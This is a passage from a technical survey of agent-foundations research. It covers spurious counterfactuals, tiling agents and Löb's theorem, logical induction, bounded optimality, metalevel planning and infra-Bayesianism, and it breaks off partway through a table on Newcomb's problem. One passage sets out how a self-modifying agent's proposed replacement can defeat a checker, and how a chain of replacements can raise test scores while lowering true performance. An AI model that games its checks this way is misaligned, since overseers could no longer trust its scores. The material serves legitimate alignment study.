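Demski and Garrabrant have two objections. An agent that is 95% sure it faces a five-and-ten problem can still find the spurious proof within that 95%. The other objection is that a defined value may still be a bad one. Suppose the road on the left is worth 5 to a robot and the road on the right is worth 10. The robot nearly always goes left. It goes right only if a cosmic ray damages its circuits, which happens one time in a billion, and a robot with damaged circuits crashes, at a cost of 100. Then

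$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{left}] = 5 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{right}] = -100$$

Both numbers are correct conditional expectations, and the robot goes left. But a working robot would have earned 10 on the right-hand road, which looks terrible only because the robot never takes it when working properly.

Conditioning can also make an action look too good. In an example from *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, a professor considers slashing his own car's tyres. He would never do this without an excellent reason, so if he conditions on having done it, he infers that he had one. But he needs to know what would happen if he slashed them now, without such a reason.

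### Forced exploration

The robot can get better evidence by picking a road at random on some trips, say 1% of them. Over a thousand trips, it goes right about five times with its circuits intact and earns 10 each time, which outweighs the one-in-a-billion crash. Random exploration gives better evidence than hardware failure because the random choice doesn't depend on whether the robot is working properly.

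Exploration works only if the agent cannot predict when it is about to explore. If it could, it might conclude that the right-hand road is fine during experiments and disastrous otherwise, and no experiment would contradict that. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a chicken rule for probabilities, under which an agent that is too sure it will take an action takes a different one.

For exploration to work, the agent must also face similar choices many times and survive its mistakes. Even then, exploration reveals only the effects of an unexpected action, which is why it misleads the security guard and the agent in the policy version of Newcomb's problem.

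### What would a correct counterfactual be?

If an agent's program outputs 5, "the program outputs 10" is a mathematical falsehood, like "7 is even". Philosophers call a conditional that starts from an impossibility a *counterpossible*. In the standard theory of counterfactuals, all counterpossibles are true, so the theory can't help an agent tell a good impossible action from a bad one.

Huang and Wen (2026) develop an alternative in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*. Their example is the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle, which is impossible. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised" seems true, while "if Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured" seems false. They add impossible worlds to the possible ones and sort them into two layers. Classical logic still holds in the first layer, where something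 impossible is the case, such as gold having atomic number 50, but it can fail in the second. A *selection function* picks the worlds relevant to a given assumption, and the conditional is true if its conclusion holds in all of them. In one of their two systems, the function must pick at least one world, so an impossible assumption no longer makes every conclusion true.

This would let an agent treat "if I took the \$10, I would get \$0" as false, but wouldn't make it do so. The logic places few constraints on the selection function, so the function could pick worlds where taking the \$10 yields \$10 or worlds where it yields nothing. Someone still has to specify which selection function is right, and Huang and Wen, whose subject is logic rather than decision-making, don't attempt this.

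As *Embedded Agency* notes, an observer who describes the five-and-ten problem can easily find the right answer by plugging in different agents and seeing which ones get the \$10. This works because the observer has already separated the agent from the rest of the universe, leaving a place where any agent can be inserted. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* tries to give the agent the same advantage with an explicit pointer to itself, so that it can vary its own decision while leaving the rest of the universe unchanged. This seems to move the difficulty to the pointer, because if the universe contains a copy of the agent or a prediction of its choice, someone has to decide whether the pointer includes those too.

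*agency and the unreliable autonomous car* retells the problem with a car that picks its route by searching for proofs. One commenter blames the program, complaining that the car's builders weren't trying to make it pick a route at all. The reply is that considering every possible action, proving what each one leads to, and taking the best looks like a very sensible design until one sees the result. Demski and Garrabrant don't expect future machines to have trouble choosing between banknotes. They think the example exposes a gap in the theory, because people make the same choice easily. Someone who knows they will take the \$10 may think that they would have to be blind to take the \$5. That counterfactual is absurd too, but it does no harm because it counts against the worse option.

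### Trusting a successor

Löb's theorem also limits which other agents a proof-based agent can trust. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that act only when they can prove an action serves their goal, and that may build a successor or rewrite themselves. "Tiling" means that each agent can approve a successor of the same design, the way identical tiles repeat across a floor.

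The successor will face situations that its builder can't foresee, so the builder can't check the successor's proofs one at a time. The builder has to show that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same formal system, this amounts to proving $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ for every statement $\varphi$ that the successor might rely on, including false ones such as "0 = 1". But by Löb's theorem, a system that proves $\Box(0=1) \rightarrow 0=1$ also proves that 0 = 1. So a consistent system can't prove that all its own theorems are true, and the builder can't approve a successor that reasons as well as it does.

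An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker axiom system. Let $T_0$ be ordinary arithmetic, let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus the axiom that everything $T_0$ proves is true, and so on. An agent that starts with $T_3$ can approve a successor with $T_2$, which can approve one with $T_1$, which can approve one with $T_0$, where the chain ends. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) also concludes that such agents need a series of ever weaker theories.

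Researchers have tried several ways around the obstacle, and each of them gives something up.

- *Parametric polymorphism* puts an unspecified number $\kappa$ into the theory and, roughly, lets an agent trust its successor's proofs with $\kappa$ reduced by one. Since nobody fixes $\kappa$, all the agents can share one theory. In *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a commenter worries that a late agent in the chain would discover that $\kappa$ has run out. The reply is that such agents never discover anything about $\kappa$ and can always tile. The cost is that their guarantees hold only for $\kappa$ steps, and they can't find out how many that is.
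- Agents can aim lower. According to the same discussion, researchers first showed provable tiling for agents that only want a good enough outcome, then for agents that only want to improve on a fallback plan. They had not yet reached agents that optimise in any stronger sense.
- *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) weakens the logic. Löb's theorem needs three principles besides self-reference: an agent knows what follows by a single inference from things it knows, it knows that it knows them, and it knows every theorem of its logic. Many standard logics of knowledge add that whatever is known is true, and many logics of belief add that nobody believes a contradiction. With self-reference, either addition leads to inconsistency. The paper offers two weaker logics that avoid this, so its agents have to do without some of the usual assumptions.
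- *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives up exact proof and settles for approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

Recent work has also moved from formal proofs to expected utility. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport proved that an updateless agent with coherent beliefs never strictly prefers to modify itself, but they assumed that the agent knows all logical facts. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a research note that has not been peer reviewed, tries to drop that assumption with *logical induction*, a way of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. It argues that as the agent learns, its own estimate of its average gain from self-modification shrinks to zero.

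To compare plans, the agent again needs the value of actions it gives a probability of zero. One version in the note avoids the need to calculate these values by assuming that what the agent actually does in one situation is the best match for anything it might do in another. The other drops this assumption and requires the agent to explore.

How much this matters depends on what successors are allowed to change. A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, Demski's call for work on tiling, would rather keep the learning algorithm fixed and let only what it learns become more powerful. Agents then don't have to certify a new way of reasoning, but this also rules out the most thorough kind of self-improvement.

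### Agents that never search for proofs

Most engineers would say that the whole difficulty comes from using proofs. A Q-learning agent never reasons about what its own program will do. After taking each bill a few times, it has $Q(5) = 5$ and $Q(10) = 10$, so it takes the \$10. Hibbard argues more broadly that requiring logical certainty makes proof-based agents too inefficient to behave intelligently. He also considers the certainty an illusion, because the agent has to assume some prior over environments and its memory could become corrupted.

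This is a good reply for repeated choices with modest stakes, but the agent still has to learn the values in the table. Suppose both start at 0 and the agent never explores. If it takes the \$5 first, it has $Q(5) = 5$ and $Q(10) = 0$, and it takes the \$5 forever. It ends up with the same wrong belief, and the same lack of evidence against it, without a spurious proof. If it explores, it learns the right values, subject to the limits described above. A neural network can estimate values for untried actions by generalising from similar ones, but it may generalise badly, and the method doesn't define the correct value of an untried action.

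An agent can also test its successors instead of proving things about them. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, describes coding agents that edit their own code and keep the versions that do well on programming benchmarks. The paper finds that an agent's benchmark score is a poor guide to how much its later versions can improve.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) proves a more general limit. Suppose a program is good if it outputs 1, and the current program outputs 0. A checker accepts or rejects every proposed replacement. One possible replacement runs the checker on its own code, then outputs 0 if the checker accepts it and 1 if the checker rejects it. So the checker either accepts a program that is no improvement or rejects one that is. The limit also holds for checkers that use randomness, even if they are allowed to be wrong up to a third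 of the time.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to Rice's theorem, a classical result. It also doesn't rule out cautious checkers, since one that rejects everything never accepts a bad replacement. If tests have a time limit and the list of proposals is finite, a checker can simulate every proposal and make no mistakes about the test score. But Moser and colleagues construct a series of replacements in which each one raises the test score and lowers the true score.

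An agent can't use exploration to learn whether replacing itself is a good idea. If it tries the replacement to see what happens, it may not be there afterwards to update its estimate, and a bad replacement may also keep poor records of the results.

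## How should an agent treat facts it has not had time to compute?

An agent that plans with the Bellman equation is assumed to know everything that follows from its model. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a bet that shows how strong this assumption is. The agent chooses between a payment of 0.6 and a payment equal to the $10^{100}$th binary digit of $\pi$. As an MDP, the bet has one state, two actions and no randomness. The optimal policy is to bet on the digit if it is 1 and take the 0.6 if it is 0, but probably no computer will ever be able to follow this policy.

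Most people would take the 0.6, because as far as they can tell the digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The same difficulty comes up in ordinary planning. An agent with a perfect map may still be unable to find the shortest route through a thousand cities, and an agent that knows the rules of chess doesn't know the best first move.

### Why probability theory doesn't help

An agent that knows what $\pi$ is can't treat the digit as a hidden state with a probability of 1/2, as in a POMDP, without breaking the laws of probability. Those laws require that if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is 1. Then "the digit is 1" follows from the rules of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and the agent must be at least as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses this argument to show that standard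 probability doesn't allow uncertainty about logical facts. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950.

Logical uncertainty also differs from uncertainty about the world in that thinking alone can reduce it. Garrabrant and colleagues compare a hidden roll of a ten-sided die with the tenth digit of $\sqrt{10}$. The probability that the die shows a 7 stays at 10% even after a day of thought. The probability that the digit is a 7 might start at 10%, fall to 1% after a day of work, and end at 0%. In a POMDP, beliefs change only when the agent acts and observes something, so thinking for longer never changes them.

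One proposed repair is for the agent to ignore an implication until it has proved it. That removes the contradiction but leaves open what probability the agent should assign to the digit in the meantime.

A better starting point is the usual argument for the laws of probability, that anyone whose beliefs violate them will accept a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But someone who gives the digit a probability of 1/2 will also lose to a bookmaker who has computed it, so an agent that no bookmaker can ever exploit has to know every logical fact. Garrabrant and colleagues relax this requirement by protecting the agent only against bookmakers with limited time to compute.

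### Beliefs as market prices

Their theory, *logical induction*, treats each mathematical sentence as an asset that pays \$1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The agent's probability for a sentence is the price at which it will both buy and sell. It has four parts:

- a *deductive process*, which publishes a growing list $D_n$ of the theorems proved by day $n$;
- a *market*, which sets a price $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$ between 0 and 1 for each sentence $\varphi$ on each day;
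- *traders*, which are programs that place orders $T_n$ each day in response to the prices so far, and whose running time on day $n$ is at most some fixed power of $n$;
- *worlds*, which are assignments of true or false to every sentence. A world $\mathbb{W}$ is plausible on day $n$ if it agrees with $D_n$ and with the rules for "and", "or" and "not".

A trader's holdings have a different value in each plausible world. Collect all of these values, over all days:

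$$\Big\{\, \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ plausible on day } n \,\Big\}$$

The trader *exploits* the market if this set has a lower limit but no upper limit, so the trader's possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. A market is a *logical inductor* if no trader of the permitted kind exploits it.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has never risked more than \$4.50 and gains 50 cents every day from then on, so this market is not a logical inductor.

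A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose the deductive process proves "$\varphi$ or $\psi$" but never settles either one. Ten shares of $\varphi$ at 20 cents and ten of $\psi$ at 30 cents cost \$5. In every plausible world at least one of the two sentences is true, so the shares are worth at least \$10.

A similar argument applies to the binary digits of $\pi$. Take a list of ever more distant digits, half of which are 1s, and suppose the market keeps charging 60 cents for a share in the claim that the next one is 1. A trader can sell a few shares, wait until someone has computed those digits, and sell again, staking only a small part of its money each time. It gains about 10 cents per share on average, so its profits grow without limit.

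### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any deductive process. Their algorithm simulates the traders and chooses prices at which those traders can't make money.

Suppose two traders trade shares in one sentence at price $p$. The first thinks the sentence is worth 90 cents and orders $4(0.9 - p)$ shares. The second thinks it is worth 50 cents and orders $12(0.5 - p)$ shares, where a negative number means selling. The orders cancel at $p = 0.6$, when the first trader buys 1.2 shares from the second. If half of such sentences turn out to be true, the first trader loses an average of 10 cents per share. As its budget shrinks, it has to place smaller orders, and the price moves towards 50 cents.

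With many sentences at once, there might be no prices at which all the orders cancel. The algorithm therefore lets the traders as a group be net buyers of a sentence only at \$1 and net sellers only at \$0, since neither trade can make a profit. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist as long as orders change continuously with prices, so traders may not follow rules such as "buy below 50 cents, otherwise sell", which jump at a single price.

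There are infinitely many possible traders, so the algorithm combines them into one.

1. It lists all the permitted traders and lets one more of them into the market each day.
2. It runs each trader with every whole-dollar budget $b$, and scales down any order that could lose more than that.
3. It gives trader number $k$ with budget $b$ a weight of $2^{-k-b}$ and adds up the orders.
4. It searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$ in any world.

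The combined trader therefore gains less than \$1 over all days. If any one trader could make unlimited profits, its weighted profits would also be unlimited. The members' weighted losses total at most \$2, so they couldn't cancel those profits, and the combined trader would eventually gain more than \$1. This contradicts the limit, so no trader exploits the market.

### What the prices come to reflect

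Most of the theorems about logical inductors are proved by showing that if the prices lacked some good property, a trader could profit from the flaw.

The price of every sentence converges, because if a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying at 40 and selling at 60. In the limit, every theorem has a probability of 1, every contradiction has 0, and the prices obey all the laws of probability. A sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute ends up strictly between 0 and 1.

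A logical inductor can give a theorem a probability near 1 long before finding a proof, whereas a simple program that searches for proofs has to wait until it finds one. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. For each input $n$, the claim "the output is 0, 1 or 2" can be proved by running the program, but that may take a million years. The logical inductor comes to give the $n$th claim a probability near 1 by day $n$. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

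If a series of claims has no pattern that the market's traders could use, the price converges to how often the claims are true. For distant binary digits of $\pi$, that means 50%, assuming that half of them are 1 and that no efficient method predicts them. Nobody has proved this, though the digits pass the usual statistical tests. Prices also come to reflect relationships between claims. For a decimal digit, the ten prices for "it is 0" through "it is 9" eventually add up to nearly 1, even before anyone knows the digit.

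The market's beliefs about itself are more surprising, given the trouble that Löb's theorem causes for agents that rely on proofs. Roughly, logical inductors come to satisfy

$$\mathbb{P}_{\text{now}}\big(\varphi \mid \mathbb{P}_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p\big) \gtrsim p$$

A logical inductor assigns a claim a probability of at least about 95%, conditional on its later probability for that claim being above 95%. It relies on its later probabilities in this way without having to prove that they are accurate.

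This trust has limits. Consider the sentence "the price of this sentence on day $n$ is below 80 cents". If the price is below 80 cents, the sentence is true and its shares are a bargain; otherwise, it is false and they are worthless. For a series of such sentences, the price converges to 80 cents and gets so close that traders can't tell which side it will fall on. An agent that supposes its later price will be exactly 80 cents should consider the sentence false, whatever its later self believes. The theorem avoids this case by replacing the sharp threshold in the formula above with a soft one.

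The market's confidence in the axioms is also limited. For any computable function $f$, its probability on day $n$ that no contradiction can be proved in $f(n)$ symbols or fewer approaches 1 as $n$ grows, but its probability that no contradiction can be proved at any length stays below 1 even in the limit.

### What logical induction leaves out

None of this settles the bet on a single digit. Changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor, so it could price "the $10^{100}$th digit is 1" at 99 cents for the next million years and still satisfy the criterion. The theorems concern what happens eventually, and Garrabrant and colleagues admit that their bounds on how long this takes are poor.

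The algorithm is also far too slow to use. To find each day's prices, it tries one list of prices after another and checks how each performs under every combination of true and false sentences. With only 50 sentences, that is about $10^{15}$ combinations for each list. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and no useful estimate of how much computation such a reasoner needs for a given task.

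Some of the gaps are unavoidable. We might want a reasoner to become certain that every number has some property as it checks more and more numbers without finding an exception. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can do this and also have logically consistent beliefs in the limit. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) continues research on the limits of computable inductive logics.

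*Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents logical induction as one way to handle unproved statements. It contrasts it with agents like Critch's cooperating programs, for which a statement either has a proof within the budget or doesn't. Logical induction produces beliefs, not decisions. The obvious way to turn those beliefs into decisions is to take the action with the highest expected payoff given that the agent takes it, but this has the same trouble with untaken actions as in the five-and-ten problem. The algorithm also has no way to decide which sentences are worth thinking about.

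### Testing anyone who promises more

Partly inspired by logical induction, Oesterheld and colleagues apply a similar idea to choices. Their agent faces a series of decision problems. In round $t$ it picks one option, estimates its reward as $e_t$, and receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The theory does not specify what rewards the other options would have given.

The agent considers a list of *hypotheses*, for example all programs that run within a certain time. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward $h_t$. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* has to meet two conditions. It must not overestimate its own rewards on average in the long run:

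$$\limsup_{T \to \infty}\ \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} (e_t - r_t) \le 0$$

It must also have a reason for rejecting any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate. Let $M$ be a set of rounds in which the agent tested the hypothesis by following its recommendation. The record of the hypothesis is

$$\ell_T = \sum_{t \in M,\ t \le T} (r_t - h_t)$$

If the hypothesis promises more than $e_t$ in infinitely many rounds, its record must go to $-\infty$ over those rounds. An agent that stops testing such a hypothesis doesn't meet this condition, because the record stops changing.

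Suppose that in every round the agent chooses between a guaranteed payoff of 0.6 and the value of a new, more distant binary digit of $\pi$. One hypothesis always recommends the guaranteed option and promises 0.6. That option always pays what the hypothesis promises, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0 and the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round onwards, the agent's estimate is therefore at least 0.6. Since the agent may not overestimate, it must earn at least 0.6 on average. If it can't predict the digits, they pay only 1/2 on average, so it has to take the 0.6 in nearly every round.

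If the certain payment is 0.4 instead, a hypothesis can recommend betting on the digit and promise 0.49. Tests of this hypothesis earn on average 0.01 more than promised, so its record rises and the agent can't keep rejecting it. The same is true for a promise of 0.499, and for promises still closer to 1/2. The agent's estimate therefore approaches at least 1/2, and it has to bet on the digit in nearly every round, even though it was never told that the digits are equally likely to be 0 or 1.

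Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses in each round. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid, and receives the reward. No hypothesis can bid more than it owns, but each gets a small allowance, such as $1/(t\, i^2)$ in round $t$ for hypothesis number $i$. Suppose the first hypothesis predicts that every digit is 1 and promises a reward of 0.9, while a reliable one bids 0.6. To win, the first hypothesis has to bid over 0.6, but the reward averages only 0.5, so it loses at least 0.1 on average each time it is tested. Its allowance adds up to about 7.5 over a thousand rounds and 14.4 over a million, so on average it can win at most about 75 of the first thousand rounds and 144 of the first million. The agent never stops testing it, but the average loss per round from these tests shrinks to almost nothing.

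Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the agent can efficiently identify an option that always gives at least some amount of reward, it will receive at least that amount on average. They also prove that if an option's rewards are unpredictable to the agent, the agent will on average receive at least that option's average reward, whether the rewards come from coin flips or from the digits of $\pi$.

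The guarantees also cover choices whose rewards depend on the agent's own program. Suppose one option gives a reward of 1/2, and the other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew all logical facts would face a contradiction, much like the machine that does the opposite of what it is predicted to do. Whichever option it knew it would choose, the other would give a higher reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the 1/2 in nearly every round, because it gets 0 every time it tries the other option. By similar reasoning, it learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

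Two such agents can also learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, even though each cares only about the present round. But this prediction is weak, because the theorem allows almost any pattern of play in which both average more than 1, given the earlier payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection.

Unlike logical induction, the theory gives a rule for action, and it avoids questions about untaken options by using only rewards the agent has received. It doesn't constrain the first bet, since the agent may begin with any behaviour. The agent also needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests. The biggest limitation for planning is that the agent aims only for the highest reward in the current round. A test that gives a low reward now and ruins every later round counts as one bad round, and the agent has to keep testing hypotheses that predict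 higher rewards. This is acceptable when the agent is betting on digits, but not when it could drink whisky or replace its own program.

### The best program for a given machine

One can also stop asking what the agent should believe and ask which program it should run. This is *bounded optimality*, which Russell and Subramanian developed in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). For a machine $M$ and a set of environments $E$, the best program is

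$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_M} V(\pi, M, E)$$

where $\Pi_M$ is the set of programs that fit on the machine and $V$ is how well the machine performs when it runs $\pi$. As in Orseau and Ring's formula, there is one maximum over programs, and slow thinking lowers the score.

Suppose the machine has one minute to choose between a payoff equal to a binary digit of $\pi$ and a certain payoff of 0.6. In 30% of cases, the digit is early enough in the expansion to compute in time. A program that misses the deadline gets nothing.

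| Program | Near digit | Distant digit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| always take the 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| always compute the digit first | 0.8 | 0 | 0.24 |
| compute if the digit is near, otherwise take the 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.66 |

(The 0.8 is the average of 1 and 0.6, since half the digits are 1 and the program takes the 0.6 when the digit is 0.) The third program is the best of these, and it doesn't contain a probability for any digit.

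However, the definition of bounded optimality needs a range of problems. If the only problem is the $10^{100}$th digit, the best program is a single line that picks the better option without computing anything, but nobody knows which line that is. Bounded optimality thus leaves the unknown fact to the designer instead of the agent, and the designer must work out the value of every program. Oesterheld and colleagues similarly find that designing a boundedly optimal agent is generally hard, and that the designer may run into the same paradoxes of self-reference the agent would have faced.

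Russell and Subramanian therefore also define a weaker standard, *asymptotic* bounded optimality. A program meets it if, when run on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well on sufficiently hard problems as the best program does on the original machine. They doubt that speeding up a design that would choose perfectly with unlimited time is the right way to build such programs, though they call this an unproven belief. If they are right, making faster approximations of AIXI would be a poor way to build a good bounded agent.

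### Thinking as an action

Good had already distinguished perfect rationality from what he called "type II" rationality, which takes the cost of thinking into account. One way to make this exact is to build a second MDP in which the actions are computations. *Learning to select computations* (2017) and *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) both define such a *metalevel* MDP:

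- the states are the agent's beliefs;
- the actions are the computations it could do next, plus one action that stops thinking and acts on the current belief;
- the transition probabilities describe how each computation might change the belief;
- the reward is minus the cost of each computation, plus the value of the final decision when the agent stops.

In this way the agent can ask whether a problem deserves more thought, which an ordinary MDP doesn't allow. If $b$ is the current belief, $u(a)$ the payoff of action $a$, and $c$ a computation, the Bellman equation becomes

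$$V(b) = \max\Big\{ \max_a \mathbb{E}_b[u(a)],\ \ \max_c \Big[ -\text{cost}(c) + \sum_{b'} T(b, c, b')\, V(b') \Big] \Big\}$$

Suppose the agent can take a reward of 0.6 or a reward equal to the output of a long program that is equally likely to print 0 or 1. Running the program to the end subtracts 0.15 from the agent's reward. A quick check subtracts 0.02 and predicts the output correctly 80% of the time.

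| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| stop at once and take the 0.6 | 0.60 |
| run the program, then choose | 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65 |
| do the quick check, then choose | 0.70 − 0.02 = 0.68 |
| do the quick check, then run the program anyway | 0.80 − 0.17 = 0.63 |

The best plan is to do the quick check, bet on the output if the check predicts a 1, and otherwise take the 0.6. The check's *value of computation*, which is how much it improves the decision minus its cost, is 0.08. For the $10^{100}$th digit of $\pi$, no quick check is known and the full computation costs far more than the bet is worth, so the agent takes the 0.6 immediately.

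This gives the intuitive answer for a single bet, but only because the model starts with a probability of 1/2 for the digit, and that probability is what needed explaining. The transition probabilities of a metalevel MDP are probabilities for the results of computations. Under standard probability theory they would all be 0 or 1, so the agent could learn nothing new from any computation. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* criticises attempts to axiomatise bounded rationality for this reason. In these attempts, the agent uses ordinary probabilities for unfinished computations, even though estimates made in limited time can't satisfy the laws of probability. The transition probabilities of a metalevel MDP therefore have to come from something like a logical inductor, or from plenty of experience with similar computations.

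The agent also has to be able to observe its own mental state. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), which reviews models of this kind in cognitive science, notes that this is reasonable for planning, where the state is the search tree built so far. But in models of how people control their attention, the control system can't directly read everything in perception and working memory, so it has to infer it from limited signals. The metalevel problem is then partially observable, which makes it harder to solve.

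Solving the metalevel MDP also takes computation, which its Bellman equation leaves out. With 20 possible computations, each of which has returned yes, returned no, or not run yet, there are up to $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, states of knowledge. If the agent in the example used up 0.3 working out that its best option was a check worth 0.08, it would waste its effort. The agent could use a third MDP to decide how long to work on the metalevel MDP, but solving the third would also take computation, so it would need a fourth, and so on.

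In practice, designers stop this regress by fixing a rule for choosing computations in advance. They may calculate the rule for a small problem or train it on many examples, so that the agent only has to apply it. Applying the rule still takes computation on the same machine that does the rest of the agent's thinking, and under bounded optimality the program's score reflects that computation. At the top level, the agent now follows a program instead of solving an MDP, and whoever chose the program had to decide how much thought to put into choosing it.

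## What can an agent learn when the world is too large for its models?

A Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the worlds it considers, and reflective oracles avoid this only by giving it unlimited computation. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Vanessa Kosoy concludes that an agent with limited computation is too big to fit into its own hypothesis class, and the world that contains it is bigger still. Appel and Kosoy (2025) also point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that an exact MDP description of the physical world would need an astronomical number of states.

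A Bayesian agent with a grain of truth comes to predict its world well, but an agent with no true hypothesis has no such guarantee. Suppose an agent watches a stream of bits. Every even-numbered bit is 0. The odd-numbered bits come from a process too complicated for the agent to model, and about half of them are 1s. The agent has only two hypotheses, that every bit is 0 and that every bit is a fair coin toss. The first 1 rules out the all-zeros hypothesis, so from then on the agent gives each even-numbered bit a 50% chance of being 1, even after a million of them have all been 0.

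A third hypothesis, in which the even bits are 0 and the odd ones are coin tosses, would fix this, but it is wrong about the odd bits. If someone who can predict the agent's guesses chooses each odd bit to make the guess wrong, the agent expects to win half its bets on those bits but loses them all. It never corrects this expectation, because neither of its other hypotheses explains the losses.

Kosoy notes that some guarantees still hold if the world is *ergodic*, roughly meaning that it settles into a fixed statistical pattern. She considers this a very strong assumption because everything interesting in the real world happens before it settles.

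### Hypotheses that leave things open

In 2020, Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish a theory called *infra-Bayesianism*, in which a hypothesis can describe one part of the world and leave the rest open. In its simplest form, a hypothesis is a *credal set*, a closed convex set of probability distributions. ("Convex" means that every mixture of two members is also a member.) The agent judges a payoff $f$ by its expected value under the least favourable distribution in the set $\Psi$:

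$$\mathbb{E}_\Psi[f] = \min_{\mu \in \Psi} \mathbb{E}_\mu[f]$$

Economists and statisticians had used such sets long before. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) motivates them with a well-known experiment. One urn contains equal numbers of red and black balls, and another contains them in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this, because red and black would both have to be below 50%. An interval of probabilities explains it if people judge each bet by its worst case. If the chance of red lies anywhere between 30% and 70%, either bet on the second urn has a 30% chance of winning in the worst case, compared with 50% for the first urn.

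Kosoy uses a stream of bits like the one above as an example in the AXRP interview. The hypothesis "the even bits are 0" becomes the set of all distributions in which every even bit is certain to be 0. The set includes distributions that no computer could calculate, so the odd bits can be arbitrarily complicated.

Suppose the agent earns 1 for guessing a bit correctly, 0 for guessing wrongly, and 0.6 for passing. On even bits it guesses 0 and earns 1. The table compares the agent on odd bits with a Bayesian agent that expects 70% of those bits to be 1.

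| Choice on an odd bit | Value if 1 has a 70% chance | Worst case over the set |
|---|---|---|
| guess 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| guess 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| toss a coin and guess accordingly | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| pass | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The worst case for the coin toss assumes that nothing can react to the toss. The infra-Bayesian agent passes and is certain to earn 1.6 per pair of bits. The Bayesian agent guesses 1 and expects to earn 1.7, but it may earn only 1.

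Averaging over the set doesn't help, because the average is a single distribution, which again assigns definite probabilities to the odd-numbered bits. Kosoy adds in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that it is very unclear how to average over a set in an infinite-dimensional space.

An agent can have many such hypotheses and give each a prior weight, as a Bayesian agent does with single distributions. If one of the sets contains the true distribution, the agent can learn this and take advantage of it without having to find out which distribution in the set is true.

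### Updating without changing one's mind

The agent needs a replacement for Bayes' rule, because updating each distribution in the set separately can make it abandon a good plan. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor (Appel's forum name) and Vanessa, shows this with a fair coin. The agent is in one of two environments, to which it assigns no probabilities, and it says "heads" or "tails" after seeing the coin.

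- In the first, it earns 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
- In the second, it earns 0.5 whatever it says if the coin shows tails. If the coin shows heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

Saying "tails" when the coin shows tails is clearly right. If the agent also says "tails" on heads, it expects 0.5 in the first environment and 0.75 in the second. If it says "heads" on heads, it expects 1 and 0.25. Always saying "tails" is the best plan because its worst case is 0.5 rather than 0.25.

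Now the coin comes up heads. An agent that looks only at what can still happen sees that each word earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so it is indifferent and may drop its plan. Diffractor and Vanessa's agent also remembers what it would have earned on average from the other side of the coin, which is 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. It adds this to what it can still earn, gets the same totals as before, and says "tails". Their full theory adds a number to each distribution to record the value of branches that the agent's observations have ruled out. This agent is updateless like Alice with her low card, but it still has a rule for learning from what it sees.

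### Newcomb's problem and Nirvana

Diffractor and Vanessa's hypotheses are sets of environments that respond only to actions, so a predictor that responds to the policy doesn't seem to fit. They solve this with the *Nirvana trick*. The set contains one environment for each policy the predictor might have predicted. If the agent ever contradicts the prediction, it enters "Nirvana" and receives infinite reward.

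| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| take one box | \$1,000,000 | Nirvana | \$1,000,000 |
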